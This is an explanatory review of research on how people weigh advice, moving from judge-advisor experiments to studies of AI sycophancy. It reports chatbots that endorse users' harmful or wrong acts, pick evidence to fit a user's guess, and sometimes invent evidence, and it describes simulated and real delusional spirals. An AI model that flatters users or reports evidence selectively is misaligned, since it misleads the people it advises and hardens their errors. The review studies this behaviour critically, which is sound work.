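# How people weigh and select AI advice when they already want a particular answer

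## How advice-taking is measured, and what it means to want an answer

Advice-taking is the process by which a person making a decision combines their own view with someone else's recommendation. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory mostly since the 1990s, at first with human advisors and lately with software. Suppose a woman has half decided to resign from her job and has drafted the letter but not sent it. She describes her situation to an AI assistant and asks whether leaving is sensible. The assistant replies that her reasons are good, and she resigns the next morning.

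The assistant may have persuaded her to send the letter. But she might have sent it anyway, phrased her question so that only one reply was likely, or read a lukewarm reply as a yes. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to measure how far advice moves a person and describe what the person wanted before receiving it. Psychologists have a standard method for the first but have paid much less attention to the second.

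### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers trace the method to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). A judge makes the decision, and an advisor gives a recommendation but has no say in how the judge uses it. In most later studies, the judge answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers the question again.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical advice-taking experiment. Thirty undergraduates typed in their best estimates of the dates of fifteen historical events from the last three centuries. They then saw each question again, with their own estimate and that of an advisor identified only by a letter, and typed a final estimate. On the paper's sample screen, the question is when the Suez Canal opened, the respondent's estimate is 1905, and advisor K's is 1830. The computer drew the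 advice at random from fifty estimates that other students had given earlier. The students weren't told the right answers during the experiment. Each final estimate with a smaller than average error earned a bonus of one shekel (about 30 US cents at the time), which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

The usual summary of the result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the judge moves:

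weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give an example in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*. The judge first answers 150, the advisor says 163, and the judge settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of a possible 13 units, so the weight on the advice is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 1 means the judge adopted it, and 0.5 means the judge split the difference. The final answer is also a weighted average of the advice and the first answer, since 0.38 × 163 + 0.62 × 150 is about 155.

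One fault of the measure is that researchers usually score a move away from the advice as no move at all. Group averages also need careful reading. Himmelstein and Budescu point out that individual weights tend to cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between, as some judges decline the advice, some adopt it and some compromise. A group can therefore average 0.38 even if nobody in it moved 38% of the way toward the advice.

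### How much weight advice deserves

The students in Yaniv's experiment gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Yaniv reports a similar result from Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997), in which participants shifted their estimates about 20 to 30% of the way towards an advisor's. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) explained advice-taking partly by egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own first answer more weight than its accuracy relative to the advice warrants. Their participants discounted good advice as well as poor advice, even though they could tell the two apart.

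Calling this a mistake requires a benchmark for the right weight. The Suez Canal opened in 1869. An estimate of 1905 is 36 years too late and one of 1830 is 39 years too early, but their midpoint, 1867.5, is off by only a year and a half. The errors in this example happen to nearly cancel, but averaging also helps more generally. Suppose that each answer equals the truth plus a random error, and that the two errors are independent, with mean zero and the same variance σ². The average of the two answers then has an error variance of (σ² + σ²)/4 = σ²/2, half that of either answer, and the typical size of an error falls by about 29%. On these assumptions, a judge who doesn't know which estimator is better does best by averaging the two answers, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

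If the advisor is more accurate than the judge, the advice should get more than half the weight. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, calculate the best weight for the advice as the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and the advisor's error variances. With a variance of 3 for the judge and 1 for the advisor, the advice should get 75%. The final answer then has an error variance of 0.75, lower than the advisor's own. So even a judge who is clearly worse at the task should keep a little weight on their own answer, because the two make different errors.

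Discounting advice sacrifices less accuracy than one might think when judge and advisor are equally good. By the same arithmetic, a judge who always gives the advice a weight of 0.27 still cuts the error variance by 39%, compared with a maximum of 50%. The loss is larger when the advisor is better than the judge. It is also larger for judges who ignore the advice on some questions and adopt it fully on others without knowing which answer is better, because they get none of the benefit of averaging.

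The case for averaging assumes that the judge's and advisor's errors are independent. If they make the same errors, averaging cannot cancel them. The students who supplied the dates in Yaniv's pool did not know the judge's estimate, but the woman with the resignation letter told the assistant what she was thinking before it replied. If its reply shifted towards her view, part of the advice was her own opinion, and a weight of one half is not obviously right for it.

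In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way to the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high-quality advice. Bailey and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it lowered the high-quality figure to 41%.

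People may still discount expert advice egocentrically even when they give it 48% of the weight, because an expert who really is more accurate deserves more than half, as Bailey and colleagues acknowledge. The shortfall with an expert could therefore be as large as the shortfall with a peer. When they put several predictors into one model, only the description predicted the weight. This doesn't quite show that labels matter and real quality doesn't, because they left the actual accuracy of the advice out of that model, having been able to code it for only 35% of the effects.

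When the advisor was described neutrally, people moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 35% on objective ones. This doesn't show that the woman deciding whether to leave her job will lean heavily on the assistant's advice. "Subjective" here covers things like stock forecasts and ratings of service providers, and the meta-analysis excludes choices between different kinds of option, such as staying and leaving.

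### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the advisor's. The student who typed 1905 can recall something that made that date seem right, but has no such reasons for the advisor's 1830. This would also explain why the more knowledgeable respondents in his studies discounted advice more, since they had more to recall. Two rival explanations are anchoring, where the judge starts from their first answer and adjusts too little, and overconfidence, where the judge overrates their own answer.

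Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, collect evidence that neither anchoring nor access to reasons fully explains why people discount advice. People still discount advice when they receive it before seeing the task, and so have no first answer to anchor on. They also do so in novel situations, where the judge has hardly more to go on than the advisor. Wang and Du argue that discounting comes from high confidence in oneself combined with low trust in the advisor, and they tested this by having people estimate the number of coins in a glass from photographs. Blurring the photographs made people less confident and raised the weight they gave advice from 0.36 to 0.45. The weight was 0.51 when the advice came from a trained advisor and 0.20 when it came from an untrained one.

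These results fit the explanation, but there is little evidence that people start out "very confident". In the first of the three studies, mean confidence was 3.43 on a scale from 0 to 6, barely above the midpoint. It is also not much of a bias for people to have little trust in an advisor they know nothing about.

A better test would make sure that judges know how accurate they and their advisor are. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, did this with 89 people in two experiments. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, marked the direction they thought it was drifting, and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial advisor's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. Each participant worked with seven advisors in turn, some more accurate than the participant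 and some less, but on average about as accurate. The benchmark weight on advice was therefore 0.5, and the mean weight participants gave it was 0.36.

Asked afterwards, participants estimated their own accuracy at 55% on average and the advisors' at 56%. Both estimates were about ten percentage points too high, but the comparison between them was right. In the second experiment, a screen displayed both accuracies before each block of trials, and the mean weight was 0.35. Participants still discounted the advice even when the screen showed that an advisor was 20 percentage points more accurate than they were.

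This rules out one form of overconfidence, the belief that one is better than the advisor, but not overconfidence in general. Zonca and colleagues found that participants' confidence far exceeded their accuracy, and that the most overconfident participants discounted advice the most. Yet showing people their own record reduced their overconfidence without changing the average weight they gave to advice. Zonca and colleagues conclude that people have the information they need but combine it badly. The access explanation could perhaps still hold in some form, since participants had seen the dots for themselves but saw the advisor's perception only as a line on a screen.

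*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter on the same kind of experiment, offers a more charitable reading. It grants that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that too much trust can turn out very badly outside the laboratory. Discounting advice might therefore be a sensible habit, even if it costs participants a few shekels in the experiment.

Merely having an opinion seems to make people worse at using advice. In Yaniv's (2012) experiments, "blindfolded" participants, who had to combine other people's estimates without forming one of their own, were more accurate but less confident than participants who had seen the question.

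### AI advisors and human advisors

Older studies of advice from machines give opposite impressions. MIT's *How we really judge AI* recounts that an influential 2015 paper found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's ("algorithm aversion"), while a 2019 paper found that people preferred advice from an algorithm ("algorithm appreciation"). Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the 2019 data, collected by Logg and colleagues, and found that the preference arose because more people adopted the algorithm's answer outright. People who compromised between their own answer and the advice did not move further towards an algorithm's answer than towards a person's.

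Recent comparisons show smaller differences between AI and human advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports fitted weights of 0.65 for a recommendation from an enterprise AI system, 0.55 for one from a personal AI and 0.55 for one from a human expert. The intervals are wide and overlap almost entirely. The ordinary weight-of-advice formula gave 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human. In the first experiment of *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept an algorithm's advice than a human's but agreed with it just as often.

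People express some reluctance about AI advice, but when they have a recommendation in front of them, they seem to give it about the same weight as they would a person's. Participants in *Me vs. the machine?* rated their preference on a scale from 0 (AI advice) to 100 (human advice) and averaged 63, with the strongest preference for humans on dating and relationships. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effects on consumers' responses to AI, also finds a small average aversion to AI.

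Whether that weight is right depends on how reliable the assistant is, which people may have no way to find out. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people can adjust to an assistant's reliability over a conversation only if they learn the correct answers. The woman won't learn the correct answer about her job before she has to decide.

### Estimates, leanings and desired answers

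In most of the classic experiments on advice-taking, participants give a first answer but have no stake in it beyond a bonus and perhaps the small pleasure of being right. A student who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, for example, has no other reason to hope that it did. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles and describes the typical laboratory study, in which participants answer quantitative questions, see the opinions of anonymous peers whether or not they asked for them, and revise their estimates within minutes for a payment that depends on performance.

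It helps to distinguish three things the woman with the letter may have before she receives advice: a first estimate, a leaning and a desired answer. If someone asked her for the chance of finding a comparable job within three months, she might say 60%. This is her first estimate, and the weight-of-advice formula applies to it directly. Her leaning is the direction she already favours, whatever the reason. She leans towards resigning, and that leaning could come from careful sums or from a bad week with her manager. She may also have a desired answer, one she wants to be true or wants permission to act on.

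A leaning and a desired answer are easy to confuse because they often coincide, but they can differ. For example, an employee may lean towards resigning because every sign suggests that the company is failing, yet love the job and want to hear that the company will recover.

The same distinction separates confirmation bias, which is favouring information that fits what one already believes, from desirability bias, which is favouring information that fits what one wants to be true. When people already believe what they hope is true, the two biases produce the same behaviour, so an experiment can tell them apart only in people whose beliefs and hopes conflict.

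Suppose the woman puts her chance of finding a new job at 30% and hopes she is wrong. One advisor says 50%, and on another occasion an equally credible advisor says 10%. Each is 20 points from her own estimate. If she gives more weight to the 50%, that looks like desirability bias. If she gives more weight to the 10%, which fits her belief that her prospects are poor, that looks like confirmation bias. If she moves too little in both cases, and by the same amount, she is only discounting advice in the ordinary egocentric way. The equal distance matters because distance alone can affect how much weight people give advice. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, for instance, people seemed to trust advice more if it was near their own view when they judged trustworthiness, but not when they judged age.

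People discount advice even about dates and moving dots, where they do not want a particular answer, so the discounting in the classic experiments is not, on its own, evidence that people hear what they want to hear. A high weight on advice does not show that someone was open-minded either, since the advice may have been what they hoped for.

### Sycophancy, and where a wish can act

So far the advice has been a fixed number on a screen. An AI assistant, however, writes its reply after reading the user's message, so it can adjust the reply to suit the user. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, support or flatter the user beyond what the merits justify. If resigning is a good idea, an assistant that says so is not being sycophantic, even if the woman is pleased to read it.

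Researchers can check a reply to a factual question against the facts, but there may be no agreed right answer about whether someone should resign. A single approving reply is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is telling users what they want to hear. Researchers could give the assistant the same circumstances twice, once from a user who leans towards leaving and once from a user who leans towards staying, and see whether it endorses both choices. Even endorsing both would not be decisive, because whether a job is worth keeping depends partly on what the person wants. The assistant may be giving good advice if it takes the user's wishes into account, but not if it changes its estimate of their chances on the job market because they sound hopeful.

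*Do we advise as one likes?* reports that human advisors also tended to abandon their own judgement for the advisee's when the two differed. They did this more often when the advisee was right, which is reasonable, but they also did it when the advisee was wrong, and even when the advisor had started out more confident than the advisee. An AI assistant that leans towards its user's view is therefore not necessarily worse than a friend the user might have asked instead.

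Users at least think they notice this tendency. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking with a chatbot, after talking with another person, or without discussing it. They rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisors, but also as more rational and more trustworthy. Donations did not differ between the three conditions.

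A wish for a particular answer can affect how people word a question, which source they consult, and how they weigh the reply. The woman might ask "Is it reasonable to leave a job that is making me ill?" or "Should I give up a steady salary with no offer in hand?" Both questions may describe her situation accurately, but they invite different replies. She might then ask the assistant instead of her cautious father, or try a second assistant if the first gives a hesitant answer. When she reads the reply, she might seize on its one encouraging sentence and skim the warnings.

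In a standard judge-advisor experiment, the experimenter writes the question and picks the advisor, so the judge decides only how much weight to give the advice. The wider literature has a similar emphasis, with 68.5% of the articles that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed covering how people use advice and 29.4% covering how they come to seek it.

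## The view that agreeable AI strengthens what users already want

The woman with the resignation letter let the assistant know which way she was leaning, and it agreed with her. Several groups of researchers think such exchanges are common and harmful. In their view, users reveal what they favour, the assistant supports it, and users treat that support as independent evidence. They become more confident without learning much about whether they are right.

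Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, is one of the main proponents of this view. She took up the subject after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts. "By default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong," she says in Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. Her co-author Dan Jurafsky adds that users know models flatter them, but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and "more morally dogmatic". The flattery can also be hard to spot. In one test prompt, the user asked whether they were wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

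Proponents of this view claim that people don't discount an assistant's agreement when they have already told it the answer they favor. This doesn't assume that users are gullible. If the woman's father had looked at her job without knowing her plans and told her to leave, she would have been right to feel surer. The assistant's agreement should count for less because she had told it her answer first.

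### How often assistants side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared human advisors with eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and the Qwen family. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the results describe that year's assistants, not today's. Another model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly rejected it, or did neither. The endorsement rate is the number of endorsements divided by the total number of endorsements and rejections.

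On 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, the humans' endorsement rate was 39%, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. Cheng and colleagues write that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", a figure that Stanford University applies to these requests and a set of Reddit posts together. That 49% is also a gap in percentage points, and the relative difference is much larger. The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) lists rates of 77% to 94% for the individual models. These average 87%, more than twice the human rate.

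These rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the user's action, and most replies did neither (68% of the human ones, and between 57% and 86% for each model). If those replies are included, the explicit endorsement rate is about 25% for the average model and 12% for humans, based on the preprint's counts. The average model still endorses about twice as often as humans do, but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13, and two of the eleven models no longer exceed the human rate.

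The Reddit posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had found to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of them when choosing between two verdicts, and in 56% when they could answer at length. The human rate is 0% by construction, so a model could disagree with the forum only by being too lenient. A model choosing at random between the two verdicts would have scored 50%. To tell leniency from poor judgement, it would help to know how often the models condemned authors whom the forum had cleared.

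A third set of 6,560 statements described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature on a document. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 22% to 71%. This set has no human comparison, but it is harder to argue that the models were giving good advice here.

Critics object to the human replies used for comparison. All but 39 of the human replies to the advice requests were highly rated Reddit comments. People who comment there have volunteered to judge strangers and have no friendship to lose, so they may be more argumentative than anyone the user would otherwise have asked. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a similar doubt in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Meng writes that such comments may not capture real social interactions,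 and that humans are also likely to be sycophantic (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). The claim about human sycophancy has some support from the experiment on whether people "advise as one likes", in which human advisors gave up their own judgement for the advisee's.

In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues grant that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose third parties with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid crowdworkers instead of Reddit users. They leave open whether people closer to the user would differ from the models more or less than these strangers did. That question matters for the woman with the letter because her alternative to asking the assistant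 is asking her father.

### What approval does to people

The dispute over baselines doesn't affect the other half of the paper, three experiments that randomly assigned participants to receive approval or disapproval. Cheng and colleagues recruited 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts that the forum had condemned and GPT-4o had excused. In one post, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum.

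In the third experiment, people recalled one of their own real conflicts and discussed it with a GPT-4o chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot had instructions to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. In all three experiments, participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The table shows ratings after approval minus ratings after disapproval.

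| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, approval from the AI made people feel 25% to 62% more in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the approving AI 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Besides these ratings and intentions, Cheng and colleagues examined the messages participants wrote to the other person. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval.

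Both main effects were smallest in the live chat, the only experiment in which people had a real stake. Perhaps people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. It is also less clear that approval misled them, because Cheng and colleagues asked for conflicts in which either side might have a case. Some participants who felt more in the right afterwards may have been correct.

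Participants trusted a reply more if they believed a person had written it, but labelling it as human or AI made no detectable difference to how much its approval changed their judgement. Approval had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. This fits the idea that users treat agreement as independent evidence, although people may also call a reply objective because it has persuaded them.

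Stanford University goes further and suggests that users couldn't tell when the AI was being overly agreeable, since they called the approving and disapproving chatbots equally objective. The evidence in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues is that 7% of participants' written comments on the approving chatbot mentioned objectivity or lack of bias, compared with 8% for the disapproving one. Few people in either group brought this up, so it is weak evidence of what the rest noticed. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people did rate chatbots as more sycophantic than human advisors.

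A more serious limit is that everyone in these experiments got a reply, so there was no baseline. The 1.04-point difference in the live chat could mean that the approving chatbot raised people's opinion of their conduct by about a point, that the disapproving one lowered it by about a point, or that each accounted for part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues checked that the approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. But the disapproving chatbot was instructed to find the user's conduct unjustified, and few people would consult an adviser like that.

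Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. That is a good reason to distrust a neutral reply as a baseline, but the study could still have included a group that got no reply. They suggest that uncritical approval may leave users worse off than no advice, but without such a group this is a conjecture.

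The conversations were also short. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model, and suggests in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that the results are "a bit of a floor". Cheng and Lee also worked on a three-week study, one of five in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, who conclude that agreeable AI changes how users approach their closest relationships.

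### Political attitudes and one-sided facts

Experiments on political opinions come closer to having the missing control group. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, talked to a GPT-4o chatbot, and rated both again. One group talked to the standard model, a second to a model instructed to validate their views, and a third to a model instructed to question them. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

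Conversations with the agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the disagreeing ones had the opposite effect. People considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, and they consistently chose to talk to the agreeing ones. In their abstract, Rathje and colleagues report these effects only for chatbots instructed to agree or disagree, not for the standard models. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how an agreeing chatbot can affect political attitudes, but much weaker evidence of how an ordinary assistant affects them without such instructions.

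The third experiment dropped the standard model and compared chatbots that gave participants facts about the topic with chatbots that only validated or disputed what participants said. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a warm, friendly style made no difference to how people judged their own conduct. If this is right, a company could train its assistant to stop complimenting users, and the assistant's choice of facts might still push them further in the direction they were leaning.

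### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how selected evidence could strengthen what users already want, even if they reason perfectly.

The user has seen some data d₀ and has a degree of belief p(h | d₀) in each possible hypothesis h. She picks one of them, h\*, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the assistant. An unbiased assistant would ignore h\* and give her an example d₁ from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws the example from p(d | h\*), which means that it gives her the kind of example she would expect to see if h\* were true. She then updates by Bayes' rule,

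p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀),

as though the example had come from the world.

Suppose the woman with the letter thinks it equally likely that people in her position do well or badly after leaving. If they do well, 80% of the stories about them are happy, and if they do badly, 20% are. She tells the assistant that she expects leaving to go well, and it draws a story as if people do well. There is an 80% chance that the story is happy, which raises her belief that leaving goes well to 80%, and a 20% chance that it is unhappy, which lowers her belief to 20%. On average, her belief rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If she had said that she expected leaving to go badly, the average would have been 32%.

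She was equally likely to say either, so the average over both cases is still 50%. This is Batista and Griffiths' first result, that averaged over everything users might have said, talking to the assistant brings their beliefs no closer to the truth. But each user has only one of these conversations, and the paper's second result is that someone who keeps getting examples drawn from the same h\* becomes increasingly certain of it. If leaving does go well, an unbiased assistant would have moved her to 68% on average whatever she had said, and more stories would have moved her closer to certainty.

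The result depends on the user believing that the examples come from the world. If she knew that the assistant had drawn them from her own hypothesis, she would learn nothing from them and should not change her confidence in it. The result holds even if she reads evidence without bias and doesn't want a particular answer. The model therefore describes how an assistant can strengthen a leaning, and it applies to a desired answer only if what she wants affects what she tells the assistant.

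Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was only that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a GPT-5.1 chatbot gave them another sequence that followed the rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it.

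| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the chatbot without special instructions. That chatbot did no better than the one that confirmed guesses on purpose. Its effect on confidence was small, at about five points. Most of the difference in confidence comes from the random sequences, which left people far less sure of themselves, with reason, since most of them still hadn't found the rule. They also dropped out more often, with 16% giving no final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

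Batista and Griffiths suggest that the standard chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for supporting examples, so it wasn't necessarily flattering anyone. A fifth group talked to a chatbot instructed to praise them enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule, so praise doesn't seem to have been what held people back.

People whose guesses the chatbot contradicted found the rule only about half as often as those who got random sequences. A chatbot that opposes the user still chooses its evidence based on what the user said, and people learned more when their guess had no effect on what they saw. This is another reason not to treat the disapproving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments as a stand-in for independent advice.

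### Users who know that the assistant may flatter them

If the harm comes from a mistaken belief about the assistant, warning people should help. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examined how much warnings help. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, that he was trapped in a false universe. Torres eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but he continued to spiral into delusion.

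Their simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it with a probability equal to her belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it flatters her, picking whatever report best supports the opinion she has just voiced and making one up if necessary. Otherwise it picks at random and reports truthfully.
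4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. Each report she takes at face value multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5, so to reach that threshold she needs twelve more reports for the false answer than against it. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

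A naive user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. If it is (π = 0), she almost never spirals. If it always flatters her (π = 1), she spirals half the time, because it invents all its evidence and the outcome depends on which opinion she happens to voice first. Even at π = 0.1, spirals are significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. As in Batista and Griffiths' model, the damage occurs because she is mistaken about where the evidence comes from.

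Forbidding the chatbot to make things up reduces the number of spirals but doesn't end them, because a flattering chatbot can still convince a user of something false by choosing which true reports to show her. When she voices the false answer, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two true reports supports it, and the flattering chatbot will always show her a supporting report if there is one. An impartial chatbot would show her one only 40% of the time.

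An informed user knows how a flattering chatbot chooses what to report, but not how often it flatters. She has to infer both this rate, π, and the truth of the claim from the same replies. She spirals much less often than the naive user, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery becomes easy to notice and she stops trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that reports only true evidence misleads her more than one that also invents evidence, and Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention. She remains vulnerable because she is uncertain about the rate of flattery and has no other source to check the chatbot against.

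The risk is small, however, for a user who knows the AI may flatter her. If she starts at 50% and her assumptions about the set-up are correct, a standard result about Bayesian updating gives her at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer, averaged over the rates of flattery she considers possible. The chance can be one in two for a naive user, so in this model a warning removes most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at this scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

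They also treat the ideal user as a best case, which real people will fall short of. But this user is worse off than a real person in one respect, because she hears only from the chatbot for a hundred rounds, while the woman with the letter can look at job advertisements or phone her father.

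## The view that AI advice informs more than it flatters

Suppose the assistant agrees with the woman that she should resign, but also mentions that her health insurance will end with the job. If she hadn't thought about the insurance, that remark might affect her decision more than the agreement does. Some researchers think this is what usually happens. They accept that assistants side with their users, but argue that assistants also raise facts and objections users have missed, and that these affect people's decisions more.

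The main evidence for this view comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a March 2026 experiment with 1,510 American adults. Cheng and colleagues compared approving chatbots with disapproving ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann also had people make some of their decisions without any chat.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chat

Each participant completed ten tasks picked at random from a set of thirty. Many are standard in experimental economics. In one, participants had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount would double but had a 10% chance of getting lost. In others, they divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimated a taxpayer's bill, or said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Seven of the thirty tasks had an objectively correct answer.

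After reading about a task, participants indicated which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "a substantial amount" or "little or nothing". One of three things then happened, and each participant experienced all three at least three times:

- **No chat (the control).** They went straight to their final decision.
- **Baseline chat.** They first discussed the task with a chatbot whose instructions Conlon and Schwardmann had written to imitate products like ChatGPT.
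- **More sycophantic chat.** The chatbot had the same instructions, plus one to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide".

Half the chats used GPT-5.2 and half used the older GPT-4o. Each began with a ready-made message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message before sending it. They then chatted for two and a half to four minutes, exchanging about nine messages in all.

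To check whether the baseline chatbot was sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might come up, such as "peace of mind" as a reason to keep money in savings. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. On average, 62% of the considerations raised favoured the participant's leaning. The chatbot was also 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument for an option if the participant leaned towards it than if they leaned the other way. This difference is better evidence of sycophancy than a single approving reply.

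The baseline chatbot agreed with participants more than it disagreed in all thirty tasks, but nearly four in ten of the considerations it raised went against them. A reply can approve of a plan and still list its drawbacks, so the 62% is not comparable with the endorsement rates that Cheng and colleagues reported.

### How Conlon and Schwardmann measure polarization

If people take an assistant's agreement at face value, those who lean towards generosity should become more generous after a chat, and those who lean towards keeping the money should keep more. The two groups should move apart. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore define polarization as the gap between the average decisions of people who leaned "up" and people who leaned "down" on the same task. They estimate how chatting changes that gap with the equation

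decision = α + β₀ × LeanUp + β₁ × Chat × LeanUp + β₂ × Chat × LeanDown + error

Chat, LeanUp and LeanDown equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. The gap without a chat is β₀. Chatting changes the decisions of people who leaned up by β₁, and of people who leaned down by β₂, so

change in polarization = β₁ − β₂

The number is positive if chatting moved the groups apart and negative if it brought them together. For example, suppose the generous group sends $2.00 on average without a chat and the other group sends $1.00. If chatting changes these averages to $1.90 and $1.10, the gap shrinks from $1.00 to $0.80, and the formula gives −0.10 − 0.10 = −0.20. To combine tasks with different scales, Conlon and Schwardmann divide each decision by the standard deviation of the control group's decisions on that task.

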